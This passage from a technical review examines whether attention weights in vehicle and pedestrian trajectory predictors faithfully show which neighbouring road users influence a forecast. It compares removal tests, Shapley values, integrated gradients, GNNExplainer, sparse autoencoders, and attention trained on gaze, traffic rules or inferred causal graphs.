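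The errors without neighbours may be too high, because the networks were trained on roads with traffic and tested on empty ones. A version of MTR retrained without neighbours, as Schöller and colleagues' networks were, might do better than 0.893.

### Choosing neighbours with hindsight

Jost and colleagues identify helpful neighbours by comparing forecasts with what happened. They acknowledge this, but it affects the result more than they suggest, because choosing neighbours this way would improve on even a perfect model's forecasts.

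Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist, and drivers in this situation let the cyclist go first 80% of the time. A model whose input leaves out the cyclist gives each outcome a probability of 50%, while one whose input includes the cyclist gives the correct probabilities of 80% and 20%. The table shows the negative log-likelihood in each case.

| What the driver does | Cyclist hidden | Cyclist visible | Cyclist visible only where it helps |
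|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the cyclist go first (80% of scenes) | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Goes first (20% of scenes) | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

No model can do better on this information than the one with the cyclist visible. Yet the cyclist counts as harmful in a fifth of the scenes, and hiding the cyclist in only those scenes lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.32. Nobody could achieve 0.32 in practice, because that requires knowing in advance what the driver will do. The three averages rank in the same order as QEANet's three errors, with the helpful-only version best and the version without neighbours worst.

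A gap between "all" and "helpful only" is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a flaw. A flaw probably accounts for some of QEANet's gap of 0.092 metres, given the difference between training and validation scenes, but the experiment can't show how much. One way to find out would be to choose the helpful neighbours without using the outcome of the scene under test, for example by training a second network to predict which neighbours will help. A better predictor could achieve any improvement that remained.

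The information bottleneck that Jost and colleagues propose is a partial test of this kind, because it has to filter neighbours without knowing the future. It is an extra module that compresses the neighbours' hidden states, and training minimises

−I(Y; T | X₂) + β I(X₁; T | X₂)

X₁ is the information about neighbours, T is its compressed version, X₂ is the target's own history and Y is the true path. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards keeping information that helps predict the path beyond what can be predicted from the target's history. The second penalises keeping anything else, and β sets the balance between the two.

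The module lowered QEANet's error from 1.053 to 1.042 metres, a small part of the gap and less than the variation between training runs. QEANet's error with no neighbours also fell, from 1.116 to 1.109, so better use of neighbours can't explain most of the improvement. On the Waymo validation data, MTR improved from 0.673 to 0.664 and EDA from 0.654 to 0.640. LAformer and BeTop got worse.

Jost and colleagues also write that MTR and EDA came to benefit more from their neighbours. The reported figures do not support this for MTR, where the difference between no neighbours and all neighbours shrank from 0.193 to 0.172 metres. For EDA, the difference hardly changed.

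With the module, MTR and EDA also reacted less to the removal of both causal and non-causal road users. A weaker reaction to removing non-causal road users does not show that a model can identify them, since a model that ignored everyone would not react to either kind of removal. Jost and colleagues conclude that the module does not help a model distinguish causal from non-causal road users.

### Training runs that disagree

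Training the same model several times gave a more worrying result for anyone who reads attention maps. Jost and colleagues trained five copies of QEANet that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then counted how many of the five copies each neighbour helped.

When the researchers ran one trained copy with five different random sampling seeds, the verdicts on most neighbours stayed the same. The verdicts from five separately trained copies agreed about as often as they would by chance. If each verdict were a coin toss, all five copies would agree on about one neighbour in 16.

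Hindsight doesn't explain this disagreement. In the cyclist example, five well-trained copies of the model would all be wrong in the same scenes, so they would agree about when the cyclist was harmful.

Near-zero effects could explain part of this result. The count uses only the sign of each Shapley value, so a parked car that changes the error by a millimetre counts as much as a cyclist who changes it by a metre. Such a small effect might be positive in one copy of the model and negative in another, yet keep its sign whenever the same copy runs again, which is the pattern Jost and colleagues observed.

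How much this explanation can account for depends on how many neighbours matter. Suppose 13% of neighbours, the share that the Waymo labellers marked as causal, had large effects on which all copies agreed, and the copies agreed on the rest only by chance. They would then be unanimous about 18% of neighbours, compared with 6% by chance alone, and the difference should be noticeable. If only 3% of neighbours had large effects, the copies would be unanimous about 9%, which would be easy to overlook. Given the counts, the copies are therefore unlikely to agree on many neighbours, but they may still agree on the few that matter most. Correlating the Shapley values between copies, or counting only neighbours above a minimum effect, would show whether they do.

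The comparison with human labels has the same weakness. Using five copies of MTR, Jost and colleagues found that causal road users were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and that results for non-causal ones followed the random baseline. They conclude that the model does not prioritise the road users who matter. But even with a good predictor, non-causal road users would be rated helpful or harmful at random, because their effects should be close to zero. Some causal road users should also be rated harmful, as the cyclist was when the driver did something unusual.

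In the same work, removing the causal road users changed MTR's minADE by 62% on average, and removing the non-causal ones changed it by 13%. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%. These differences are far larger than the variation between training runs, so the causal group matters more across the copies of each model. But whether a particular neighbour improves a particular forecast still varies from copy to copy.

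### Why the results from 2021 and 2026 differ

The disagreement does not seem to come from how Makansi and colleagues combined their scores. They kept only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, which hides any harm done by the others but still gives a high score when a neighbour helps strongly. The 2021 models scored close to zero, so there was little help for harmful neighbours to cancel out.

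The two studies therefore describe different predictors. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ did equally well with and without information about neighbours, while QEANet and LAformer did 6% to 7% better with it. MTR, EDA and BeTop, which were trained on Waymo data, did about 20% better with it. Newer designs, more interactive scenes and longer forecasts could each have contributed to the difference, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Schöller and colleagues had already suggested that interactions between vehicles might be easier to predict than those between pedestrians.

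There is therefore no general answer to whether trajectory predictors use information about neighbouring road users. The finding of no use still applies to the models that Makansi and colleagues tested, and probably to others trained on similar data. It would be wrong to assume that neighbours have no effect on the predictions of a recent model trained on Waymo data.

### Reading one network's attention

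Published attention maps nearly always come from one trained network. If five separately trained copies of QEANet differ in which neighbours improve their predictions, a map from one copy can at best describe that copy. The map could still be faithful, because one copy may really rely on neighbours that the others don't. But a claim that "the model has learned" to attend to merging vehicles is about the design and its training data, so it needs evidence of the same pattern in several copies.

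None of the trajectory studies above compared attention weights between training runs. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained ten copies of each model with different random seeds. In one example, two copies gave the same correct answer with high confidence while attending to completely different words. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between copies. Two other explanation methods, one based on gradients and one that fits a simple model around each prediction, were similarly unstable, so the instability probably comes from the networks themselves and not only from the use of attention weights.

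Attention weights also have no sign, so a weight of 0.67 can belong to a neighbour who makes the forecast better or to one who makes it worse. In QEANet, many neighbours make it worse. Even an attention map that faithfully showed who affected the forecast would therefore not show whether they improved it.

A researcher who wants to publish an attention map of a scene could first delete all the neighbours in that scene and print the new forecast beside the old one. If the path and its probability hardly change, the ranking of neighbours explains nothing about the forecast. If they do change, the next step is to repeat both the map and the deletion with several separately trained copies of the model, because a reader can't otherwise tell a learned rule from an accident of one training run. Five training runs take a lot of computation for a large predictor, but Jost and colleagues did them for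 four of their five models.

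## Attention compared with known causes and other explanation methods

Removal tests show which road users a model depends on, but recorded traffic data does not label which road user caused another to slow down. If researchers generate traffic from fixed rules instead, they know the cause of every stop and can check whether the attention weights identify it.

### A simulated crowd with known causes

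In *SMEMO*, Marchetti, Becattini and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of this kind to test their pedestrian predictor. Between 3 and 10 simulated walkers start on a circle with a radius of 6 metres and head straight through its centre, each at a constant speed between 1 and 2 metres per second. If two of them would come within 1.2 metres of each other, the slower one stops until the faster one has passed. The model takes 2 seconds of movement as input and predicts the next 4.

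No walker has to stop during the first 2 seconds, so a walker's own track never shows that the walker is about to wait. But in recorded traffic, the target has often already begun to react. When Marchetti and colleagues retrained SMEMO with a memory that always returned zeros, its average error rose from 0.17 to 0.52 metres, about the same as for a network that processes each walker separately.

SMEMO's network writes to and reads from a set of memory cells at every time step. To make the model easier to interpret, the researchers gave each walker five cells of its own and let it read only the cells of other walkers. The network compares a learned key with each readable cell and uses softmax to turn the similarities into weights. A walker's attention to a neighbour is the sum of the weights on that neighbour's five cells.

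These sums also have to add up to 1. With two neighbours, an even split gives each 0.5. Marchetti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that neither neighbour matters for the forecast, but it could also mean that both matter equally. With nine neighbours, an even split gives each about 0.11, so a weight of 0.3 is high for one of nine neighbours but low for one of two.

In one example with three walkers, the two slower walkers had a very high attention weight on the fastest while they waited for it to cross. The fastest, which never had to stop, had equal weights on the other two. Once it had crossed the centre, the slowest walker's weight moved to the second-fastest, which was next to go.

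The researchers then scored the weights over the whole test set. For every moment when a walker was standing still for a faster one, they checked whether the faster walker had the highest attention weight among the neighbours. They did the same for two other predictors that compute attention at every future time step. In the last column, 1 means that the predicted walkers crossed the centre in exactly the right order.

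| Model | Correct cause | Average error | Crossing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEMO | 71% | 0.169 m | 0.827 |
| SR-LSTM | 48% | 0.217 m | 0.777 |
| AgentFormer | 39% | 0.243 m | 0.701 |

Marchetti and colleagues do not say how often a guess would be right, but the rules allow a rough estimate. If all group sizes are equally common and every walker except the fastest stops equally often, choosing one of the other walkers at random would be right about 18% of the time. But the cause is always a faster walker, and speed is visible in the input. Choosing a faster walker at random would be right about 42% of the time, or somewhat less if the slowest walkers do most of the waiting. AgentFormer's attention is no better than this rule, and SR-LSTM's is only slightly better. SMEMO's is clearly better, although a stronger rule, such as choosing the nearest faster walker who has not yet crossed, might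 match it.

A low score may mean that the model has not learned who blocks whom, or that it has learned this but its attention does not show it. The three models rank in the same order in every column of the table, which fits the first explanation. Removing the neighbour with the highest weight and checking whether the forecast changes would help to distinguish the two. Marchetti and colleagues removed walkers from one episode. Without the fastest walker, SMEMO predicted that the second would no longer wait, which is what the rules require. They did not use such removals to score the attention weights.

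The accuracy figure also covers only moments when a road user is blocking the way. Like the test of PlanT with the rule-based driver, it can't show whether the attention weights are spread evenly when no road user matters.

Information about the walkers can also mix across their separate memory cells, because what the network writes for a walker depends partly on what it read for that walker one step earlier. The second walker's cells can therefore contain information about the fastest one, just as the bus token in the earlier example contained information about the cyclist.

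### From simulated walkers to real traffic

The simulated walkers react only by stopping and never swerve, hesitate or negotiate. Each episode has one possible future, determined by a rule that uses only positions and speeds. All the walkers aim to cross the circle, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can estimate what different people intend.

Performance on this dataset is also a poor guide to performance on recorded pedestrians. Expert-Goals, one of the best models on the recorded data, had an error of 0.571 metres in the simulated crowd, slightly worse than the 0.552 metres of a simple linear forecast. Moreover, the version of SMEMO that identified 71% of the causes was trained on simulated walkers. The versions that predict real pedestrians have different weights, and their attention may follow different rules.

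For real pedestrians, Marchetti and colleagues could only show an example. In one ETH-UCY scene, the model gave two people on a possible collision course high attention weights for each other, while a third person's weights were not clearly higher for anyone. The researchers write that it is extremely hard, if not impossible, to label causes precisely in real motion, because people's reactions also depend on where they are trying to go.

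Researchers could still run a more demanding test in simulation by checking whether attention increases with the size of the true effects from the crowd simulator that Rahimi and colleagues used.

### Integrated gradients beside attention

When the true causes are unknown, some researchers compare attention with a second explanation method. If two methods work differently but select the same neighbours, each seems more trustworthy.

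*SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) makes this comparison for a model of mixed traffic. The model represents road users as points in a graph and links those within 20 metres of each other. The strength of each link is 1 divided by the distance between the two road users. The network computes attention weights from their features and the link strength, and it receives no map.

The second method was integrated gradients, which divides a network's output among its inputs. A plain gradient, which reflects only a small change, can miss an important input. If a model predicts braking whenever a cyclist is within 10 metres, moving the cyclist from 5 metres to 4.9 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients instead starts from a baseline input, which represents missing information, and moves in small steps to the actual input:

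IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path from x′ to x)

Here xᵢ is the actual value of input i, xᵢ′ is its baseline value, and F is the output.

Carrasco and colleagues applied the method to the link strengths in four scenes from German intersections. In one, the strongest link was between a cyclist and a car behind it that was about to turn right. In another, the important links connected three vehicles, one of them waiting at a give-way sign. They write that attention and integrated gradients gave similar results, but report no correlation or other measure of agreement.

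Some of this agreement follows from the formulas. Suppose an attention head gives neighbour j a weight αⱼ and a value vector vⱼ, and the weighted vectors add up to u. If eⱼ is the link strength, then

∂u/∂eⱼ = c αⱼ(vⱼ − u)

where c depends on how the network uses link strength. The gradient contains the attention weight as a factor. A neighbour with almost no attention along the whole path from the baseline therefore gets almost no attribution through that head, whichever neighbour it is.

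Both methods also use distance. A neighbour 5 metres away has a link strength of 0.2, and one 20 metres away has 0.05. Carrasco and colleagues do not name their baseline, but if it was zero, the nearer neighbour would get four times more attribution than the farther one for the same average gradient. Attention takes the same link strengths as input, so the two methods could agree on nearby road users for this reason alone.

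Integrated gradients, as used here, also does not measure a neighbour's whole influence, because changing a link strength leaves the neighbour's position, heading and type in the input. A neighbour whose heading matters a great deal could still have a low attribution.

A retraining experiment provides better evidence that SCOUT's attention is useful. When Carrasco and colleagues replaced it with fixed weights based on distance, the prediction error rose by 37%. Learned attention evidently helps prediction more than distance weighting does, but this does not show that the weights in a particular scene faithfully reflect what influenced the model's prediction.

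### Choosing a baseline

Choosing a baseline is especially difficult for traffic data. In image recognition, a black image often represents missing information. *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a speed of zero, by contrast, means that a car has stopped. A zero baseline also gives a parked van's speed an attribution of exactly zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero, even though the model may depend on the van being stationary.

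Lu and colleagues instead added random noise to positions, speeds and headings, and used zeros only for categories such as the type of object. They applied this version to VectorNet, a predictor that uses attention to combine vehicle tracks with map lines. They used the negative squared error as the output F, so their attributions measure how much an input improves the forecast, as the Shapley values for error did.

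One study compared two copies of VectorNet at the same American intersection, one trained on traffic from a Chinese expressway and the other on traffic from an American roundabout.

| Training data | Target's own track | Other road users | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Roundabout | 58% | 26% | 16% |

An attention map of neighbours can't provide this comparison because it omits the information about the target that bypasses attention. The table also shows how much the answer depends on training data, since the design was the same in both cases. In one failed forecast, a model gave high importance to an irrelevant vehicle and little to the road border that should have constrained the turn. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain how a model moves from correlations to causal relationships. They did not compare the attributions with VectorNet's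 attention weights.

### GNNExplainer and altered scenes

*Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) extended the SCOUT approach to a model that also includes lanes. It used three kinds of explanation: attention, a method called GNNExplainer, and changes to the scene.

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce the forecast. For each scene, it learns a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every link and feature, by minimising

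distance(y, ŷ) + α₁‖M‖₁ + α₂H(M) + β₁‖F‖₁ + β₂H(F)

The first term keeps the masked forecast y close to the original forecast ŷ. M is the mask for links and F is the mask for features. The terms with ‖·‖₁ penalise large masks, and the entropy terms H push each mask value towards 0 or 1. Attention weights are a by-product of making the forecast, whereas GNNExplainer tests many masks against the model's output.

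In a busy city-centre scene, the two methods highlighted similar interactions, but GNNExplainer was more sensitive to all the links with the target. The researchers also tested both methods across the dataset by selecting everything with an importance of at least 0.8, then checking whether the forecast changed when they removed the selected parts or kept only those. They counted two forecasts as the same if they were within 2 metres of each other. The table converts their scores into percentages, using their definitions.

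| Method | Share of graph selected | Forecast changed after removal | Forecast changed when only this share remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36% | 57% | 96% |
| GNNExplainer | 19% | 47% | 97% |

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues describe these results as similar. But the attention-based selection covered nearly twice as much of the graph, so removing it should change more forecasts even if the selection was no better. A fair comparison would remove equal amounts of the graph and include a random selection of the same size.

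The last column is more troubling. If its scores follow the definitions, neither method found a part of the graph that could reproduce the forecast by itself in more than 4% of scenes, although GNNExplainer searches for such a part. The researchers may instead have reported the share of forecasts that stayed the same, in which case both methods did very well. They do not discuss the figures, so it is hard to tell which they reported.

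Neither column measures whether the methods agree. Selections of 36% and 19% could have similar scores without sharing any links. The evidence of agreement is therefore still a few pictures. A rank correlation between the two sets of link weights, averaged over scenes, would have measured agreement directly.

The network computes the attention weights in its encoder before it generates ten possible paths, so all ten share the same weights, but GNNExplainer can produce a separate mask for each path. At a T-junction, it rated pedestrians on the crossing most important for a predicted right turn and gave more importance to surrounding cars for a path straight ahead.

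Some important road users were not interacting with the target. The researchers found a strong focus on vehicles and on pedestrians on the pavement who seemed only to mark the edge of the road. They suggest that the model used them this way because its map contained only the centre lines of lanes. Carrasco and colleagues had offered the same explanation for SCOUT's links to parked cars, which appeared in two of their four scenes. Two methods can therefore agree that a road user is important, and both can be faithful to the model, without showing that the road user interacts with the target.

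Changing the input provided more direct evidence. Hiding all the lanes raised the minADE over ten paths from 0.94 to 2.11 metres, but hiding all the other road users raised it only to 0.99. Hiding just 5% of the other road users' past positions raised it to 0.97. More than half of the increase from hiding all the other road users may therefore come from unfamiliar gaps in the tracks rather than the loss of useful information.

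Neighbours had a much larger effect in some scenes. The researchers changed a bicycle's track so that it crossed the target's path, and removed the vehicle in front of the target. Eight of the ten predicted paths then slowed sharply, and the other two turned right. This shows that the model can react sensibly to a changed scene, but the researchers did not report whether the bicycle also had a high attention weight. Comparing attention weights with the effects of such changes over many scenes would have tested the attention map more directly than a second map could.

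### Sanity checks for explanation methods

An explanation method can produce convincing pictures that have little to do with what a network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed a test for this problem. A saliency map is a picture of which inputs an explanation method marks as important. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and reruns the method. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned in training.

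Lu and colleagues cite this work as a warning about guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass importance backwards through a network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version of relevance propagation for transformers as one of two standard alternatives to raw attention. This version distributes the output score backwards through the attention steps and the other parts of each layer, keeping the total the same at every layer. This prevents importance from disappearing, but there are many ways to divide a total, and most of them would not match a neighbour's influence.

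Neither SCOUT nor the later graph model was published with a check of this kind. It would be particularly useful for SCOUT, because a network with random weights would still receive link strengths that favour nearby road users. If attention and integrated gradients also agreed in the random network, their agreement in the trained network would be weak evidence of anything it had learned. If they agreed only in the trained network, a removal test on the same scenes, like the one Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used as their reference, could show whether the selected neighbours affect the forecast.

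### Features inside a predictor

A newer method is to look for meaningful features inside the network instead of ranking its inputs. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a half-size version of Wayformer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and approximately reconstructs the original from that list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the scene.

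Their autoencoder had 49,152 features and could use at most 128 of them for any one scene. After training, it used 26,999 of the features. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly. One seemed to represent left turns and another slight right turns. A third might represent dense traffic, and a fourth seemed specific to a single scene, which suggests overfitting. Others remained ambiguous.

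Labelling features by eye has the same weakness as interpreting attention maps by eye, but Motzkus and colleagues also tested the left-turn label. They increased that feature's value in randomly chosen scenes and passed the result to Wayformer's decoder. The predicted paths shifted left, and changing this feature moved them much further than changing the other features tested. This is direct evidence that the feature influences the forecast. However, the feature concerns the target's own manoeuvre, so the test does not show which neighbours matter or whether attention identifies them.

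The method also has limited resolution. Replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction moved the forecast by an average of 26 centimetres, even with no features changed. The effect of a single neighbour may often be smaller than that.

Motzkus and colleagues write that thorough benchmarking is not yet possible because there are no known correct explanations to compare against. This is still a serious obstacle for real traffic, but Marchetti and colleagues had already produced such a reference for simulated traffic. Training a predictor like Wayformer on their simulated crowd would let researchers test attention, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and sparse autoencoders against the same known causes.

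## Training attention to match human judgement or causal links

Removal tests and attribution methods examine a predictor after training. Some researchers instead change the training so that people can read the attention weights as explanations. They take the desired weights from recordings of people's gaze, an assumption that attention changes slowly, a hand-written traffic rule, or a second network that infers who affects whom.

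### Encouraged and enforced attention

Most of these designs add a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention loss

The attention loss is low when the weights match the pattern the researchers want, and λ sets how much it counts in training. Neither this loss nor the prediction loss measures how much each road user influences the prediction. Suppose the desired weights are 0.9 for a cyclist and 0.1 for a van, but the network predicts best by relying on the van. It could match those weights and still rely on the van by giving the van a much longer value vector, by mixing information about it into the cyclist's token in an earlier layer, or by carrying that information through another attention layer that isn't penalised. Wiegreffe and Pinter's text models learned to copy another model's predictions while using different weights, which shows that ordinary training can change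 the weights without a corresponding change in the predictions.

A designer can instead enforce a pattern by building it into the calculation. If the network multiplies a neighbour's contribution by a gate of 0, nothing about that neighbour gets through at that step, however long its value vector is. This guarantee applies only to that step and only to closed gates, because later layers may ignore information that an open gate lets through.

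In language research, hard attention uses one network to hide some of the words and a second to predict from the rest. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* describes it as more faithful than ordinary attention but potentially less accurate, because the second network never sees the full text. Encouraging attention to focus on fewer words, without hiding the others, can also make a model perform worse. In the same paper, a penalty on spread-out weights eventually left one highlighted word per sentence, "with" in one and "rug" in the other. The attention map was no longer plausible, and the model's classification score on that task fell from 0.815 to about 0.793.

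### Attention supervised by gaze

In *AVGCN*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) recorded where people looked while they steered a virtual pedestrian through a crowd. Participants saw the crowd from above, and its members followed the tracks of real pedestrians. For each moment, the researchers took the gaze points from a 0.2-second window, centred a bell curve on each, and measured the height of the curves at every pedestrian's position. They scaled these heights to add up to 1 and used them as target weights.

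An attention network then learned to produce similar weights from everyone's position and velocity. Its loss was

(error in the next step of motion)² + β KL(a, a_gaze)

where a is the network's weights, a_gaze is the target weights, and β was 0.5. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are and is zero only when they are identical. The trajectory predictor uses the resulting weights to combine information about neighbours, and it needs no gaze data once training is over.

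The network also sets the width of the bell curves. Liu and colleagues wanted narrow curves in dense crowds, where people concentrate on a small area. But very wide curves give everyone almost the same target, so the network could lower the gaze loss by widening the curves and spreading its weights evenly. Reporting the widths would show whether this happened.

Adding the gaze loss lowered the average error for the next step from 0.092 to 0.085, although the error rose slightly on one of the five pedestrian datasets. When Liu and colleagues added the gaze-trained weights to a version without learned attention, the average error for complete paths fell from 0.454 to 0.416 metres. The first improvement can be attributed to gaze because only the gaze loss differs, but the second may be partly or wholly due to adding learned attention.

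The evidence about the weights themselves consists of two scenes. In one, two people were close behind the virtual pedestrian. The participant looked at them, and the network gave them the highest weights. But the full predictor then sets the weight of anyone outside a 120-degree field of view to zero, because real pedestrians can't see behind themselves, so it would discard the two weights that the researchers present as a success.

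This filter is a form of enforced attention, but information can get around it because the predictor has two layers that exchange information between pedestrians. In the first layer, information about someone behind the target can enter the representation of an oncoming pedestrian, and the second layer can then pass it to the target's representation.

Gaze is also an imperfect standard for a predictor's attention. People may look at someone to check that there is no danger, or notice someone without looking directly at them. The information a network needs to forecast recorded motion may also differ from what a person needs to steer. Liu and colleagues showed that gaze can be a useful training signal, but they did not remove any pedestrians to check whether the weights match each pedestrian's influence on the network's output.

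### Attention that changes little over time

Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Smooth Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, needed no recordings of human attention. They based their model on *Social Attention* and assumed that a driver's attention does not change rapidly. In support, they cite evidence that people shift their attention more slowly when they do it deliberately, and a study of attention shifts in infants. Their added loss is

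L = Σₜ Σᵢ √( Σⱼ (θᵢⱼᵗ − θᵢⱼᵗ⁻¹)² )

where θᵢⱼᵗ is the weight that road user i gives to neighbour j at time t.

Suppose a car's weights on two neighbours switch from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. If this happens in one step, the penalty is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. If it happens over three equal steps, each step adds about 0.28 and the total is again 0.85. The penalty therefore discourages weights that go back and forth, but it is the same for a sudden switch and a gradual one. The penalty is zero if the weights stay fixed on the wrong car, so only the prediction loss can train the network to attend to the right one.

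Cao and colleagues tested the weights by simulating two cars swapping lanes while 20 others drive straight on. The car behind waits for the one in front to finish. Each of the two should therefore attend to the other and ignore the other 20.

The model with the smoothness loss had lower errors than the same model without it, and about the same errors as a version with the correct weights imposed. Its advantage was larger with 13 training trajectories than with 130. It also had the lowest errors on INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded traffic at merges, intersections and roundabouts.

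In the published examples, Cao and colleagues' model gives more attention weight to the correct car than *Social Attention* does. But Cao and colleagues also added a loss on the whole predicted sequence, which *Social Attention* lacks, so the examples can't show that the smoothness loss improved the weights. Plotting the weights of their model without the smoothness loss would have isolated its effect.

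Weights in this design are easier to interpret than in most transformers. Each value vector describes one pair of vehicles, and there is only one attention step at each moment, so a neighbour with a weight of zero has no direct influence at that moment. The simulation would also have made a removal test easy. Deleting any of the 20 bystanders should leave the forecast unchanged, and deleting the other merging car should change it.

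### A traffic rule as the target

A car approaching fast from behind usually matters more to a driver than a parked car the driver has already passed. In a bachelor's thesis from Karlsruhe, *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory Prediction*, Baden (2024) turned this intuition into a formula for scoring neighbours. Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) then presented the design in a conference paper, *TPK*.

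The formula gives each road user an egg-shaped personal space that stretches in its direction of travel. A neighbour's score depends on how far the neighbour is inside the target's space and how quickly the target is moving into the neighbour's space. The thesis version also lowers the scores of stationary neighbours. Softmax then makes the scores add up to 1. The formula needs only positions and velocities, so no one has to label any scenes. But because it uses only these, even a network that matched it perfectly would rank neighbours by visible motion rather than intention.

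The researchers added an attention layer between road users to HPTR, an existing transformer predictor. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own copy of the layer, but all three use the same formula. The researchers tried two ways of combining the network's weights with the rule's scores, which can differ. For example, the network might give a van 0.7 and a cyclist 0.3, while the rule gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

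- Multiplication gives 0.07 and 0.27, which become 0.21 and 0.79 after rescaling to add up to 1.
- Gating takes a weighted average, σ × network + (1 − σ) × rule, where the network learns a σ for each neighbour. If σ is 0.5 for both, the result is 0.40 and 0.60.

With gating, the network could learn to set σ to 1, which would remove the rule's influence, so the researchers added a KL loss that pulls the combined weights towards the rule's scores. They multiplied this loss by 0.1 because, in early experiments with equal weighting, training reduced the attention loss almost to zero but did little to improve the forecasts.

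The gated rule left the average minADE at 0.82 metres and lowered the minFDE from 1.49 to 1.46 metres. Results were slightly worse on a measure that also penalises low confidence in the best path. The final model, which also restricts forecasts to physically possible motion, had a higher minADE of 0.90 metres. Baden and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to that restriction.

Baden and colleagues' main evidence about the weights is a correlation between forecast error and the average difference between attention and the rule. The correlation was 0.13 in a network trained without the rule, so forecasts tended to be slightly worse when attention differed more from the rule. It rose to 0.23 with the gated rule and was 0.12 in the final model. They present the increase as better interpretability and suggest that a large difference could be used to alert a safety driver.

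Even a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in error. Difficult scenes could also cause both larger errors and more unusual attention. The correlation is also a poor measure of how well attention matches the rule, because a network that matched it exactly would have no departures to correlate with error.

The thesis adds that the 0.23 comes from the network's own scores, which the layer uses only after combining them with the rule's. The correlation was −0.13 for a simpler rule based only on distance. Baden and colleagues say this rule produced no meaningful correlation, although −0.13 is as far from zero as the 0.13 they treat as evidence.

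The thesis also tests the layer more directly. Baden trained two networks with an older rule designed for pedestrians, then replaced the rule's scores with false ones and measured the error again.

| Scores given to the layer | minADE, multiplication | minADE, gating |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule as in training | 0.85 m | 0.83 m |
| 1 for a random neighbour, 0 for the rest | 0.88 m | 0.84 m |
| Random scores | 0.86 m | 0.82 m |
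| Equal scores | 0.86 m | 0.87 m |

With multiplication, the second row forces all of the layer's attention onto one arbitrary road user, regardless of the network's own scores. An attention map would be completely wrong, but the average error rose by only 3 centimetres. Individual forecasts may have changed more than that, since gains and losses can cancel in an average, as they did in Roelofs and colleagues' test. Comparing the predicted paths would show how much they moved.

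Baden concludes that the layer has limited influence. He suggests that its residual connection may let through little information about neighbours, and that many scenes contain a car driving straight ahead. Another explanation is that information can pass between road users by routes the rule does not constrain. Other layers of HPTR can already exchange this information, and the decoder reads the encodings of all the neighbours again after the guided layer.

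### Gates from an inferred causal graph

CRiTIC, the model in *Curb Your Attention*, goes furthest towards enforced attention. It first encodes each road user separately. A causal discovery network then looks at every pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for whether one affects the other. Together these numbers form a matrix A, and the attention layers use it as a set of gates:

output = (Φ ⊙ A)V′ + α(Φ ⊙ (1 − A))N

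Φ contains the usual softmax weights, V′ contains the normalised value vectors, and N contains random noise. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries together, and α sets the strength of the noise.

In the earlier scene, the car's softmax weights were 0.24 for itself, 0.67 for the cyclist and 0.09 for the van. Suppose the gate is 1 for the cyclist and 0 for the van. A road user's gate for itself is always 1. The car's update then combines 0.24 times its own value with 0.67 times the cyclist's. The van contributes only noise during training and nothing afterwards, when α is zero and a threshold turns each gate fully on or off. The remaining weights add up to 0.91. If the cyclist's gate also closed, only the car's own weight of 0.24 would remain. CRiTIC's weights can therefore show that no neighbour matters, which ordinary softmax weights can't.

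The noise masks the faint signal that comes through a nearly closed gate, such as one of 0.01, so a later layer can't recover the signal by amplifying it. Normalising the value vectors presumably stops the network from making them long enough to outweigh the noise.

The network could still avoid the noise by leaving every gate open, so the researchers added a sparsity penalty. It is the KL divergence between the predicted probability q that a gate is open and a small target probability p. In its usual form, this is

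q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If p is 0.1, the penalty is zero when q is 0.1, about 0.04 when q is 0.2 and about 0.51 when q is 0.5. The network therefore has to keep only a few links. Two training tasks, neither of which needs human labels, guide which links it keeps. One is trajectory prediction, and the other is reconstructing hidden parts of the encoded tracks from linked road users.

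The researchers use "causal" in the limited sense of Granger causality, in which one road user causes a second one's motion if the first's past improves predictions of that motion beyond those made from the second's past alone. Two cars that stop for the same traffic light could pass this test without either affecting the other. The researchers leave such common causes to future work.

The researchers tested robustness by removing the road users that people had labelled non-causal in *Causal Agents*. The table compares CRiTIC with MTR, the predictor they built it on, for forecasts of the self-driving car's trajectory. The last column measures the size of each change, whether or not it was an improvement.

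| Model | minADE, original | minADE, after removal | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m (21.5%) |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links open | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m (16.0%) |
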